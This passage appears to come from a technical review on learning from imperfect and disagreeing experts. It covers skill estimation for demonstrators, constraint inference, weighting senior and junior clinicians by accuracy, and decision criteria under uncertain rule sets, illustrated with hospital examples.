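Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Imitating the Imperfect* with a method called LEOS-IL. They assume every demonstrator mixes the same two kinds of behaviour, one good and one poor, in different proportions. The poor behaviour can be as consistent as the good. A demonstrator's skill, α, is the share of their steps that come from the good behaviour, where a step is one action in one state.

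Nobody has labelled the steps as good or poor, but the records do show who took each one. LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict this. If each demonstrator supplies the same number of steps, and x is the score for how likely a step is to be good, then

P(demonstrator i took the step) = [α_i × x + (1 − α_i) × (1 − x)] / [the same expression summed over all demonstrators].

With two demonstrators whose skills are 0.9 and 0.1, a step that is certainly good came from the first with probability 0.9. The formula also works in reverse, so a kind of step that comes from the first demonstrator nine times out of ten must be good. To use it, the learner needs the skill levels, which it estimates at the same time:

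1. Assign each demonstrator a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the scoring model so that its scores, put through the formula, predict who took each step.
3. Treat every step that scores above 0.5 as good, and set each demonstrator's skill to their share of good steps.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. If all the skill estimates end up nearly equal, start again from new random values.
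5. Ask an expert to check a few of the labels, and reverse all of them if most are wrong.
6. Train a policy in the simulator with the scores as its reward, and keep correcting the scoring model with the policy's own attempts.

### Results for wide and narrow ranges of skill

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots with six demonstrators. In one test, the demonstrators' skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so about nine steps in ten were poor. The last three rows of the table give the reward on Ant, a four-legged robot.

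| | Skills from 0.1 to 0.9 | Skills from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated skill | Below 0.004 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Share of "good" labels that were right, before the policy training | 99.9 to 100% | 43 to 79% |
| The same, after the policy training | 99.9 to 100% | 88 to 99.9% |
| LEOS-IL's reward | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Best competing method without labels | 1,744 | 1,473 |
| Imitation of the good steps only | 5,660 | 5,542 |

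When demonstrators' skills fall in a narrow range, the errors in the estimates are large compared with the skills. On Ant, LEOS-IL estimated a skill of 0.148 for the weakest demonstrator, whose true skill was 0.05, and 0.246 for the strongest, whose true skill was 0.15. It ranked all six correctly, but the strongest appeared only 1.7 times as skilled as the weakest when it was actually three times as skilled. If experienced clinicians are about equally good, estimates of their skill may have the same problem.

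ILEED did little better than behavioural cloning on Ant and worse on some other robots, as expected when poor behaviour is not random. On a swimming robot in the wide-range test, ILEED's best policy at any point in training scored 345, above LEOS-IL's 305, but ILEED's last five policies averaged only 17. The comparison favours LEOS-IL, because it could practise in the simulator to correct its scores and ILEED could not. A hospital could not let a system practise on patients in this way.

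The tests of LEOS-IL also had two advantages that a real user would lack. During policy training, LEOS-IL keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring steps as examples of good behaviour, and Pan and colleagues set this share to the true average skill. When they doubled it from 10 to 20 per cent in the narrow-range test, the reward on Ant fell from 5,932 to 1,757. They also made the demonstrators by mixing steps from two saved versions of one trained policy, so the demonstrators fitted the model perfectly.

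Real demonstrators differ in more than skill. If one clinician treats mostly children and another mostly adults, a classifier can tell them apart by their patients alone. LEOS-IL attributes every difference between demonstrators to skill, so it could rate treating children as good or poor behaviour. Before using it, a hospital would have to match the patients across clinicians or remove the data that reveals such differences.

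### Why a few questions to an expert are still necessary

If every skill α changes to 1 − α and every score x to 1 − x, the formula gives exactly the same predictions. The records therefore fit equally well whether a demonstrator behaves well nine times in ten or badly nine times in ten. We can use the data to separate the two kinds of behaviour, but not to tell which one is good.

The Dawid–Skene model has the same ambiguity. The usual remedy is to assume that most raters do better than chance, but this would give the wrong answer in the narrow-range test, where every demonstrator behaves badly most of the time. Pan and colleagues instead asked an expert about five steps, and found that asking about only one step worked about as well.

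One question is enough when anyone can recognise the good behaviour, as with a robot that either runs or stumbles. For the three drivers, the answer depends on whom the company asks. A road safety officer would call stopping good, which gives the third driver a skill of 1 and the others 0. A manager who looks only at delivery times might say the opposite, which would reverse every skill estimate.

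### Stating how imperfect a demonstrator is

Instead of estimating skill, a learner can accept someone's statement of how good each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* takes this approach to inferring rewards. For each demonstrator k, the user declares a limit, ε_k, on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner then keeps only the rewards for which

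best achievable total reward − demonstrator k's total reward ≤ ε_k

holds for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards but can never bring one back. Many different demonstrators can therefore narrow down the answer even if none of them is good.

In the grid experiment, each demonstrator knew how to use only one of the 20 portals on a 20-by-20 grid. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the gap between the best behaviour under the inferred reward and the truly best behaviour fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations at once, the gap fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The model trained on their examples preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all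 five.

The method depends on accurate limits, because a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward and one that is too loose rules out very little. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

The same idea could apply to prohibitions, with a limit on how often each expert breaks a rule. If the hospital says that clinicians A, B and C each break a prohibition on at most 5 per cent of occasions, their records are compatible with prohibitions on actions 1, 2 and 4. A limit of zero would rule out the prohibition on action 2, because C took that action once. But the records would also be compatible with no prohibitions, just as a reward that is equal everywhere always passes the test above. The learner would still need evidence that the actions were tempting.

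Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, do apply a person's judgement of quality to constraints. Someone sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner knows the reward for the task and looks for the penalties that best explain the sorting. If R_i is demonstration i's average reward per step, including penalties, the probability that i belongs in a better group than j is

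exp(β × R_i − m) / [exp(β × R_i − m) + exp(β × R_j)],

where β sets how closely the sorting follows the rewards. The margin m makes the learner separate two groups more widely. When m is 0, a difference of 3 between β × R_i and β × R_j gives a probability of 95 per cent. When m is 2, the difference has to be 5 to give the same probability. The user can therefore indicate that one violation is much worse than another.

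In a simulation with two forbidden regions, one ten times as bad as the other, the method identified both as forbidden. Its penalty estimates improved when its input included the fact that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. In another test, a running robot had to stay below position 8. The method inferred this limit with a mean squared error of 0.073, which corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of a unit. The method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) placed the limit near the robot's starting point and had a mean squared error of 69.7.

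However, Papadimitriou and Brown's learner received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations with labels, while the other learner received 200 unlabelled ones, some of which broke the rule, so the comparison mainly shows how much the labels help. Because people rank demonstrations rather than demonstrators, the same clinician's demonstrations can be ranked good one day and bad another. The method doesn't determine how much to trust that clinician's other choices.

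### The skilled expert who cuts corners

ILEED and LEOS-IL model a single kind of quality in each demonstrator, and their tests mostly measure success at a task. But an expert can succeed at a task while breaking safety rules. For example, a driver who speeds through amber lights arrives sooner, and a surgeon who skips a safety check finishes sooner. If the hospital weights experts' prohibitions by their success, it may give the most weight to the surgeon who skips the check.

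People break traffic rules even in datasets made for training self-driving cars. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, checked four collections of recorded traffic for speeding, near-collisions and similar problems, and found undesirable driving in them. Some departures from the rules are sensible, though. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measures how closely road users follow given rules and notes that people bend them slightly to keep traffic moving or deal with unusual situations.

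When the rules are written down, a learner can score rule-following separately from closeness to the experts. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the British Highway Code on speed, following distance and giving way into automatic checks. A driving model that had only copied simulated experts passed 92.9 per cent of the checks. After further training that rewarded it both for passing and for staying close to the experts, it passed 97.6 per cent. A hospital trying to infer its rules from demonstrations doesn't have a full set of checks like these.

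Disobedience and lack of skill distort inferred prohibitions in opposite directions. A clumsy expert takes needless detours, and each one can look like evidence of a prohibition. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* predicts that, if experts are inefficient, its method will learn false constraints that make their behaviour look efficient. An expert who carelessly breaks a rule makes it look as if the rule doesn't exist.

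Constraint-learning methods tend to assume that a demonstration may earn less than the best possible reward but never breaks the constraint. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) formalizes this assumption.

### What a version for prohibitions would need

To handle both problems, a learner would need one number for each expert's skill and another for their rule-following. Let t be the probability that an expert would take an action if it were allowed, and r the probability that the expert obeys the rule when tempted. Then

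P(expert takes a forbidden action) = t × (1 − r).

The 2 per cent slip rate assumed earlier for clinician C could come from a temptation rate, t, of 40 per cent and a 95 per cent rate of following the rule when tempted. Skill affects t, because an expert who doesn't notice a shortcut can't be tempted by it. An unskilled clinician may therefore have a perfect record on a rule that they would break as soon as they saw the advantage.

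For the same reason, a perfect record means little unless the rule was tempting to break. The table gives the probability that an expert never takes a forbidden action in 20 opportunities:

| | Obeys 95% of the time when tempted | Obeys 50% of the time when tempted |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation of 40% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Temptation of 5% | 95% | 60% |

When temptation is high, a perfect record is about 58 times as likely from the careful expert as from the careless one. When temptation is low, the ratio is only 1.6, and about 180 opportunities would be needed for equally strong evidence. Most clinicians will not have that many for any single rule.

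The hospital can get around the shortage by using prohibitions that nobody disputes, such as a ban on giving a drug to a patient with a recorded severe allergy to it. It can estimate r from how often a clinician breaks these prohibitions when tempted, then use that estimate for disputed actions. This assumes that people who obey one rule also obey others, but a clinician who is strict about allergies might still be careless about doses.

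The learner would also need data on harm. If B takes an action that A avoids, B may be breaking a real rule, or the action may be harmless. The learner cannot distinguish the two from behaviour alone. For the same reason, LEOS-IL has to ask an expert which behaviour is good and which is poor. An expert who watches a robot stumble can answer at once, but harm from breaking a safety rule may be rare. If an action injures one patient in 500, the chance of seeing any injury in 20 uses is about 4 per cent. The hospital would need about 1,500 uses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury, and would still have to compare those patients with similar patients who did not receive the treatment.

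Two recent methods use evidence of harm to separate safety from success. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with a few demonstrations labelled as successful but unsafe, such as drives that ran a red light, and a large unlabelled collection that mixes safe and unsafe ones. It compares groups of demonstrations because a group of K unlabelled ones includes at least one that is safe with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the share that are safe. Even if only a fifth are safe, a group of 16 will include a safe one about 97 per cent of the time. The learner gives a higher penalty to the behaviour in the groups labelled unsafe, and then mostly imitates demonstrations with a low penalty.

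SafeMIL sorts the unlabelled demonstrations into safe and unsafe. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) treats safety as a matter of degree, which is more realistic for drivers who speed slightly. The learned policy imitates the whole collection while keeping its expected cost below a limit. In simulated tests, both methods produced safer policies than earlier methods without reducing reward.

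Neither SafeMIL nor OSIL estimates how well each demonstrator follows the rules. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* estimates a risk tolerance for each constraint, but it treats the demonstrations as coming from a single expert. ILEED and LEOS-IL produce an estimate for each demonstrator, but they don't distinguish success from obedience to the rules. No published method appears to estimate both for each expert while using data on harm and accounting for how tempting each violation was.

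A hospital could approximate one by averaging SafeMIL's cost over each clinician's records and comparing these averages with a separate measure of skill. Like Lim and colleagues' comparison of practices, this would be fair only between clinicians whose patients were about equally ill.

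## Whether to defer to the senior expert

Many hospitals lack the data to estimate each clinician's skill from records, but every hospital knows who its senior clinicians are. Suppose A is a consultant with 25 years in practice, and B and C are juniors. The hospital could use seniority to settle their conflicts in at least three ways, with different results.

As the senior expert, A could decide every conflict. The merged rules would be A's list, with gaps filled from B and C, and would forbid actions 1, 2, 3 and 4. If C were the senior expert, the same policy would allow action 2 because C took it once, probably by mistake.

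Alternatively, each clinician could have one vote, with A breaking ties. All three have a verdict on action 3, so they cannot tie. B and C would outvote A, and the rules would allow the action.

The hospital could instead use A's seniority only to set its starting estimate of A's reliability, and raise or lower that estimate as evidence came in. Whether A's refusal of action 3 prevailed would then depend on how accurate the three clinicians turned out to be and how much weight a given level of accuracy deserves.

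### How many juniors balance one senior

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (Shapley and Grofman) derive the best weights for experts of known accuracy. In the simplest case, an action is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the experts err independently. Each expert is right with probability p, whether the action is dangerous or harmless.

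If an expert forbids an action, the probability of that verdict is p if the action is dangerous and 1 − p if it is harmless. The verdict therefore multiplies the odds of danger by p/(1 − p). An expert who allows the action divides the odds by the same figure. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each expert the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and adds up the weights on each side. An expert who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

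A senior who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. A junior who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of 1.10. Two juniors who agree with each other therefore balance the senior exactly, and three who agree outweigh the senior.

| Juniors who all disagree with the senior | Probability that the senior is right | Accuracy the senior would need to balance them |
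|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 99.6% |

A hospital that always sides with the senior is assuming, in effect, an accuracy that few people have on difficult questions.

If A, B and C have these accuracies, and A avoids action 3 because A thinks it dangerous, the votes make it equally likely to be dangerous or safe, so the decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed danger is again eight times as bad as a false prohibition, so that an action is forbidden when its chance of being dangerous is above one in nine. Four juniors would then be needed to lift A's ban, but one junior's refusal would be enough to override A's permission. Under this assumption, deferring to a senior who forbids something is much easier to justify than deferring to one who allows it. Both conclusions depend on how common dangers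 are. If only one action in ten is dangerous, two juniors are enough to lift the ban, and one junior's refusal no longer overrides A.

According to *Are two better than one*, a majority vote among three people beats following the best member if any two members' weights add up to more than the third's. If the senior is right 90 per cent of the time and each of two juniors 75 per cent, the juniors' weights add up to exactly the senior's, and the majority is also right 90 per cent of the time. If the juniors are right 80 per cent of the time, the majority reaches 92.8 per cent. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, it falls to 86.8 per cent, so in a small team with weak juniors, following the senior is the better policy.

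When each junior is right 75 per cent of the time, the best rule gives the senior two votes and each junior one. This rule is right 92.8 per cent of the time with three juniors and 94.9 per cent with five. Giving the senior one vote and letting them break ties is equally accurate with any number of juniors, because the two rules differ only where the evidence is evenly balanced. A much better senior should have more weight. For example, a senior who is right 95 per cent of the time should prevail against three juniors who are each right 70 per cent of the time.

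Even quite weak members can improve a group's decisions. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a group of five that does better than an expert alone when two members each have three times the weight of each of the others. If the two strong members are right 90 per cent of the time and the three weak ones 60 per cent, the group is right 87.7 per cent of the time with equal votes, which is worse than either strong member. The unequal weights raise this to 92.7 per cent, because the weak members then affect the result only when the two strong ones disagree.

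### Letting evidence revise the ranking

All of this assumes that we know how accurate the experts are. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out that the log-odds rule is optimal when it uses the experts' true accuracies, but people usually have only estimates. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that no rule based on estimated accuracies is optimal under the frequentist approach, which makes no prior assumption about how good the experts are. This is an argument for the third form of deference, because seniority can supply that assumption.

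For example, the hospital could start by assuming that the senior was right in 18 of 20 imaginary cases and a junior in 15 of 20. It then tests both on 40 old cases in which later research has settled whether the action was dangerous. If the senior gets 30 right and the junior 36, their estimated accuracies become 80 and 85 per cent, and the junior now deserves slightly more weight. If the hospital had started with 200 imaginary cases each, in the same proportions, the same results would have left the senior ahead, at 87.5 per cent to 77.5. The more imaginary cases the hospital starts with, the more it defers to the senior, so it should choose the number before seeing the test results.

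The imaginary cases also prevent extreme estimates, as the imaginary ratings do in the Bayesian Dawid–Skene model. Without them, a senior who gets all ten test cases right would have an infinite weight. With the 20 imaginary cases added, the senior's estimated accuracy is 93 per cent. Short tests are still unreliable. Each person needs about 50 test cases before the gap between a true accuracy of 90 per cent and one of 75 per cent is twice its standard error.

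Structured expert judgement, a formal way of combining experts' estimates, can also weight experts by tested performance. In Roger Cooke's version, experts give a range for each unknown quantity and for some quantities whose true values the analyst knows. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. A prohibition is a yes-or-no verdict with no range to score, so a hospital could use only the principle of testing experts on questions with known answers.

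### What years in practice predict

Whether to give a senior expert's rule more initial weight depends on how well seniority tracks accuracy. In *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) looked for studies published between 1966 and June 2004 that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. They excluded studies of fewer than 20 doctors and found 62 evaluations in 59 articles. The studies measured too many different things to pool, so the reviewers tallied the results by direction.

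Ajmi and Aase (2021), in *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, repeated the exercise for studies published from June 2004 to November 2020 and found 63 evaluations in 52 studies. The direction had largely reversed:

| As experience increased, quality of care | Choudhry and colleagues | Ajmi and Aase |
|---|---|---|
| Fell on all or some measures | 45 | 14 |
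| Did not change | 13 | 22 |
| Rose on all or some measures | 2 | 27 |
| Rose and then fell | 2 | No such category |

It doesn't follow that older doctors have improved this much. Ajmi and Aase also counted the number of cases a doctor had treated as experience, and a busy surgeon of 40 may have treated more than a less busy one of 60. They also did not formally assess the quality of the studies. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that their own result may be partly a generational effect. Doctors who trained before evidence-based medicine became standard may have adapted to it less well than later generations will adapt to future changes.

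In the 2005 review, all 12 evaluations of knowledge found that doctors' knowledge declined with experience. Of the 19 evaluations of whether doctors followed treatment standards, 14 found that performance also fell with experience on at least some measures. Of the seven evaluations of health outcomes, four found worse results with more experience on at least one measure, and three found no difference.

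Safety was the clearest exception in the later review. Of 11 studies, six found that experienced doctors did better on at least some measures, and five found no difference. Four of the six covered only surgical patients. Much of the benefit comes early, though. In Epstein and colleagues' study of births, which Ajmi and Aase describe, complication rates fell by 0.21 per cent a year in the doctor's first decade of practice, 0.11 per cent in the second and 0.05 per cent in the third. This gives more reason to distrust beginners than to prefer someone with 30 years' experience to someone with 15.

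Two American studies of patients aged 65 and over show the contrast between medicine and surgery. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) covers 736,537 admissions under hospitalists, who treat only patients in hospital. Hospitalists work in shifts, so a patient's doctor depends mostly on when the patient arrives, which makes it less likely that older doctors had sicker patients. *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (2018) covers 892,187 patients who had one of 20 major operations that could not wait.

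| Doctor's age | Deaths within 30 days, hospitalists' patients | Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| 40 to 49 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 50 to 59 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% | 6.3% |

Tsugawa and colleagues, who carried out both studies, suggest that knowledge matters more in medicine and manual skill more in surgery, according to HospiMedica's *Fewer Deaths of Patients with Older Surgeons in ED*. Practice also matters, since the doctor's age made no difference to mortality among hospitalists with more than about 200 admissions a year.

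The surgical result is less certain than it looks in the table. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combined ten studies, including the one behind this result, and compared older surgeons with middle-aged ones instead of young ones. The odds of death were 14 per cent higher with the older surgeons, but results varied widely between studies, and older surgeons may take on harder operations. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies with 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, but the differences were inconsistent and often not significant. Only three of the studies covered medical rather than surgical care, and in those younger doctors' patients seemed to do better. Heybati and colleagues rated every study as having at least a moderate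 risk of bias.

None of these studies measured whether doctors know which actions are dangerous, and patients' deaths depend far more on their illnesses than on their doctors' ages. The closest evidence is Berk and colleagues' study of 829 emergency cases that ended badly or caused concern, which Ajmi and Aase also review. Doctors with at least 18 months' experience were 34 per cent less likely to have made a reasoning error. If a junior is wrong 25 per cent of the time, a 34 per cent reduction would give a senior an error rate of 16.5 per cent. The senior's weight would then be 1.62, about one and a half times a junior's, so two juniors who agreed should outweigh the senior. The senior would need an error rate of 10 per cent to balance them.

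Where seniority does reflect manual skill, copying the senior's rules may be dangerous. An experienced surgeon may safely attempt an operation that a beginner should refuse, just as a car with better brakes can safely pass closer to a wall. A system that inferred its rules from the senior surgeon's record and applied them to everyone would let the beginner attempt the operation too.

### Using the senior as the answer key

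A hospital that estimates the juniors' error rates by scoring them against a senior clinician's diagnoses assumes that the senior is always right. Walter and Irwig warn against this assumption because it biases the estimated error rates of everyone compared with that clinician.

The bias can be large when dangers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the senior correctly judges 90 per cent of the dangerous actions and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. The senior then forbids 45 dangerous actions and 95 harmless ones, 140 in all. A junior who makes no mistakes forbids all 50 dangerous actions, including the 45 the senior forbids. If the senior's judgements are used as the answer key, a junior who copies them, mistakes included, gets full marks, while the junior who makes no mistakes seems to miss 95 of 140 dangers, or 68 per cent.

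The Dawid–Skene model avoids this by treating every clinician as fallible. If a hospital has too few clinicians or too few shared actions to use that model, it is better off testing everyone, including the senior clinician, on cases with settled answers.

### What seniors know and what juniors copy

The best reason to defer to a senior expert is that a junior may never have seen some rare dangers. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 500, a junior who has given it to 200 patients has a 33 per cent chance of having seen an injury, while a senior who has given it to 3,000 has almost certainly seen one. A single accuracy score hides this advantage because few test cases involve such dangers. Conway and colleagues' study of 66,933 emergency admissions, which Ajmi and Aase also describe, fits this idea, since having a doctor with more than 20 years' experience was associated with lower mortality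 only among high-risk patients.

One memorable injury can lead a senior doctor to ban a drug that helps far more patients than it harms. When only the senior refuses to use a drug, it is useful to ask what the senior has seen, then check it against records from more patients than any one doctor could treat. If the danger is real, the juniors can change their own lists, and the hospital no longer has to rely on rank.

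Seniors also answer for what their teams do, and it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for following a rule they think is dangerous. This is a good reason to let a senior overrule the system for their own patients, but a weaker reason to impose the senior's list of prohibitions on other doctors' patients. A team in an emergency also needs one person who can end an argument quickly. A hospital that merges prohibitions in advance has more time, so it can check the evidence first and have the senior decide only the conflicts that remain.

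But a senior expert's rules may be out of date. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their results is that doctors acquire a "toolkit" in training and do not regularly update it. In a survey of 1,211 doctors by Ayanian and colleagues, those under 40 were more likely to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as lidocaine given as a precaution. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* found that older physicians were weaker at critical appraisal, which may be one reason old beliefs survive.

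Choudhry and colleagues also suggest that doctors who trained long ago find it easier to add a new procedure than to accept a change that involves doing less, such as less aggressive surgery for early breast cancer. If so, these doctors would have particular trouble with new prohibitions, which require them to stop doing something familiar. When the case against an action is recent, a senior's continued use of it would therefore be poor evidence that it is safe.

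Deference also causes a problem before anyone merges the lists, because juniors tend to do what their seniors do. Suppose each of three juniors copies the senior half the time and otherwise judges independently, with 75 per cent accuracy. When all four agree, they have a 3.9 per cent chance of being wrong, nearly ten times the 0.4 per cent the hospital would calculate if it assumed independence.

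However, a junior who disagrees with the senior cannot have been copying them. The disagreement therefore keeps its full weight of 1.10, while agreement is worth only 0.34. A hospital that knows its juniors are deferential should give their disagreement more weight than their agreement, provided they did not copy the disagreement from each other. If all three juniors are following the same colleague, the senior should outweigh them at these accuracies.

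Copying is hard to detect in demonstrations because a junior who avoids an action under supervision may only be following the senior's orders. If junior B never gives a drug while senior A is on the ward, B's 20 refusals may reflect only A's rule. The hospital can compare B's choices on A's shifts with B's choices for similar patients when A is away, and count only the choices made in A's absence as B's own.

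## Acting when the experts' rules cannot be merged

Weighting experts by accuracy or seniority settles a conflict by deciding who is more likely to be right. This doesn't help when the experts agree on the facts but weigh them differently, as A, B and C might over the pain drug that occasionally causes serious bleeding. It is hard to tell from records how often this happens, because an expert who holds a different principle can leave the same record as one who keeps making the same mistake.

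### Three psychiatrists, three standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) investigated one set of disagreements by interviewing the experts. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, ADHD and other problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly the reply stated the limits of an AI system. Before rating the replies, they spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

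The raters still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 for statements of limits to 0.30 for active listening. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Disagreement was greatest on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores were about 0.60 points from the group's average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

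In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. The most lenient first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the user would keep talking and seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. The strictest emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI system cannot see. This psychiatrist gave high marks for stating limits only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average of 3.8 for stating limits. More practice with the scales would not reconcile these two standards.

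The correlation of 0.09 somewhat exaggerates the conflict, because a rater who gives nearly every reply the same score can't agree with anyone about which replies are better. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but elsewhere treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The strictest psychiatrist's average severity score of 4.7 could therefore mean that the replies were very dangerous or almost harmless. Nobody rated a reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which seems right. Trained experts do have principled conflicts about safety, but a study of three American-trained psychiatrists can't establish how common these conflicts are.

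People who train models on experts' ratings usually average them. Suppose two psychiatrists consider any reply that scores below 4 unacceptable. The first gives 4 to a reply that sends the user straight to emergency services, and the second gives it 1. A reply that keeps the user talking gets 1 from the first and 4 from the second. A third reply does a little of each and gets 3 from both. The averages are 2.5, 2.5 and 3, so a model trained on them would learn to write the third reply, the only one that neither psychiatrist accepts. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating, and storing that approach with each rating instead of merging the ratings.

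### Four ways to satisfy uncertain rules

Keeping the rule sets separate leaves open what a system should do when it has to act. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, developed an answer for robots that have inferred several candidate rule sets, each with a probability of being the true one. A course of action scores 1 for each rule set it satisfies and −1 for each one it breaks. They propose four criteria for choosing:

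- Most likely: satisfy the most probable rule set and ignore the others.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many rule sets as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: multiply each score by the rule set's probability and maximise the total. This selects the action with the best chance of being acceptable.
- Chance constrained: set a risk limit, such as 20 per cent. Keep the most probable rule sets until their probabilities add up to at least 80 per cent, drop the rest, and maximise the weighted total over those that remain.

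Suppose a hospital has three rule sets, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patient could receive one of three treatments. If a criterion rates two treatments equally, the system chooses the one with the greater benefit.

| Treatment | Benefit | Set 1 (0.5) | Set 2 (0.3) | Set 3 (0.2) | Chance of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | 50% |
| Q | 8 | Forbids | Allows | Allows | 50% |
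| R | 5 | Allows | Allows | Forbids | 80% |

The most-likely criterion uses only set 1, which allows P and R, so the patient gets P. Under maximum coverage, Q and R tie with two sets each, and the patient gets Q. Minimum regret selects R. The chance-constrained criterion also selects R with a risk limit of 20 per cent, but with a limit of 50 per cent it keeps only set 1 and selects P. Each treatment is correct under at least one reasonable criterion, so the choice of criterion in effect decides the treatment.

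Shah, Li and Shah tested three of the criteria on a robot that sets a dinner table. The robot had to place eight items, three of them stacked in a fixed order, so there were 6,720 valid sequences. From 30 demonstrations, the learner had inferred 25 candidate rule sets, and the true one was the fourth most probable.

| Criterion | Rule sets considered | Runs that broke a true rule, out of 20,000 | Different sequences used |
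|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable rule set lacked one of the stacking rules, so a robot relying on it broke that rule about half the time. Considering just three rule sets almost eliminated the problem, even though the true set wasn't among them, presumably because another set included the missing rule. This is a good reason not to act on a single best guess. The more cautious criteria used fewer of the valid sequences. That matters little at a dinner table but could matter in a hospital, where the unused options may be treatments.

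The table-setting robot could satisfy nearly all its candidate rules at once, but in another of Shah, Li and Shah's examples the rules conflicted. Two rule sets with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 were compatible with each other but not with a third, which had a probability of 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfied the first two and broke the third, while minimum regret satisfied the third and broke the first two. They nevertheless recommend maximum coverage when each rule set comes from a different expert, because it finds the largest common ground. This seems doubtful when several experts share a rule set. If eight experts out of ten follow one set and the other two each follow a slightly different set of their own, maximum coverage may satisfy those two sets and break the one that eight experts follow. Counting experts instead of rule sets avoids this, and is equivalent to minimum regret with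 each set's share of the experts as its probability.

If experts disagree on principle, a weight of 0.3 means only that 30 per cent of them hold that view, or that somebody decided to give it that much influence, not that it has a 30 per cent chance of being right. All four criteria also treat every violation as equally bad. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes agents that try to obey as many important norms as possible at the lowest violation cost. In the hospital example, if breaking set 3 is ten times as bad as breaking either of the others, the expected cost is 2.3 for P, 0.5 for Q and 2.0 for R, so Q is the best choice.

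### Making the rule depend on the patient

Adding a condition to a rule can resolve some conflicts. Expert A might object to action 3 only for patients who bleed easily, while experts B and C might have used it only on patients who don't. A condition on the patient determines which rule applies to the next patient, whereas with separate constraint models for each type of expert, we would still have to choose which model to use.

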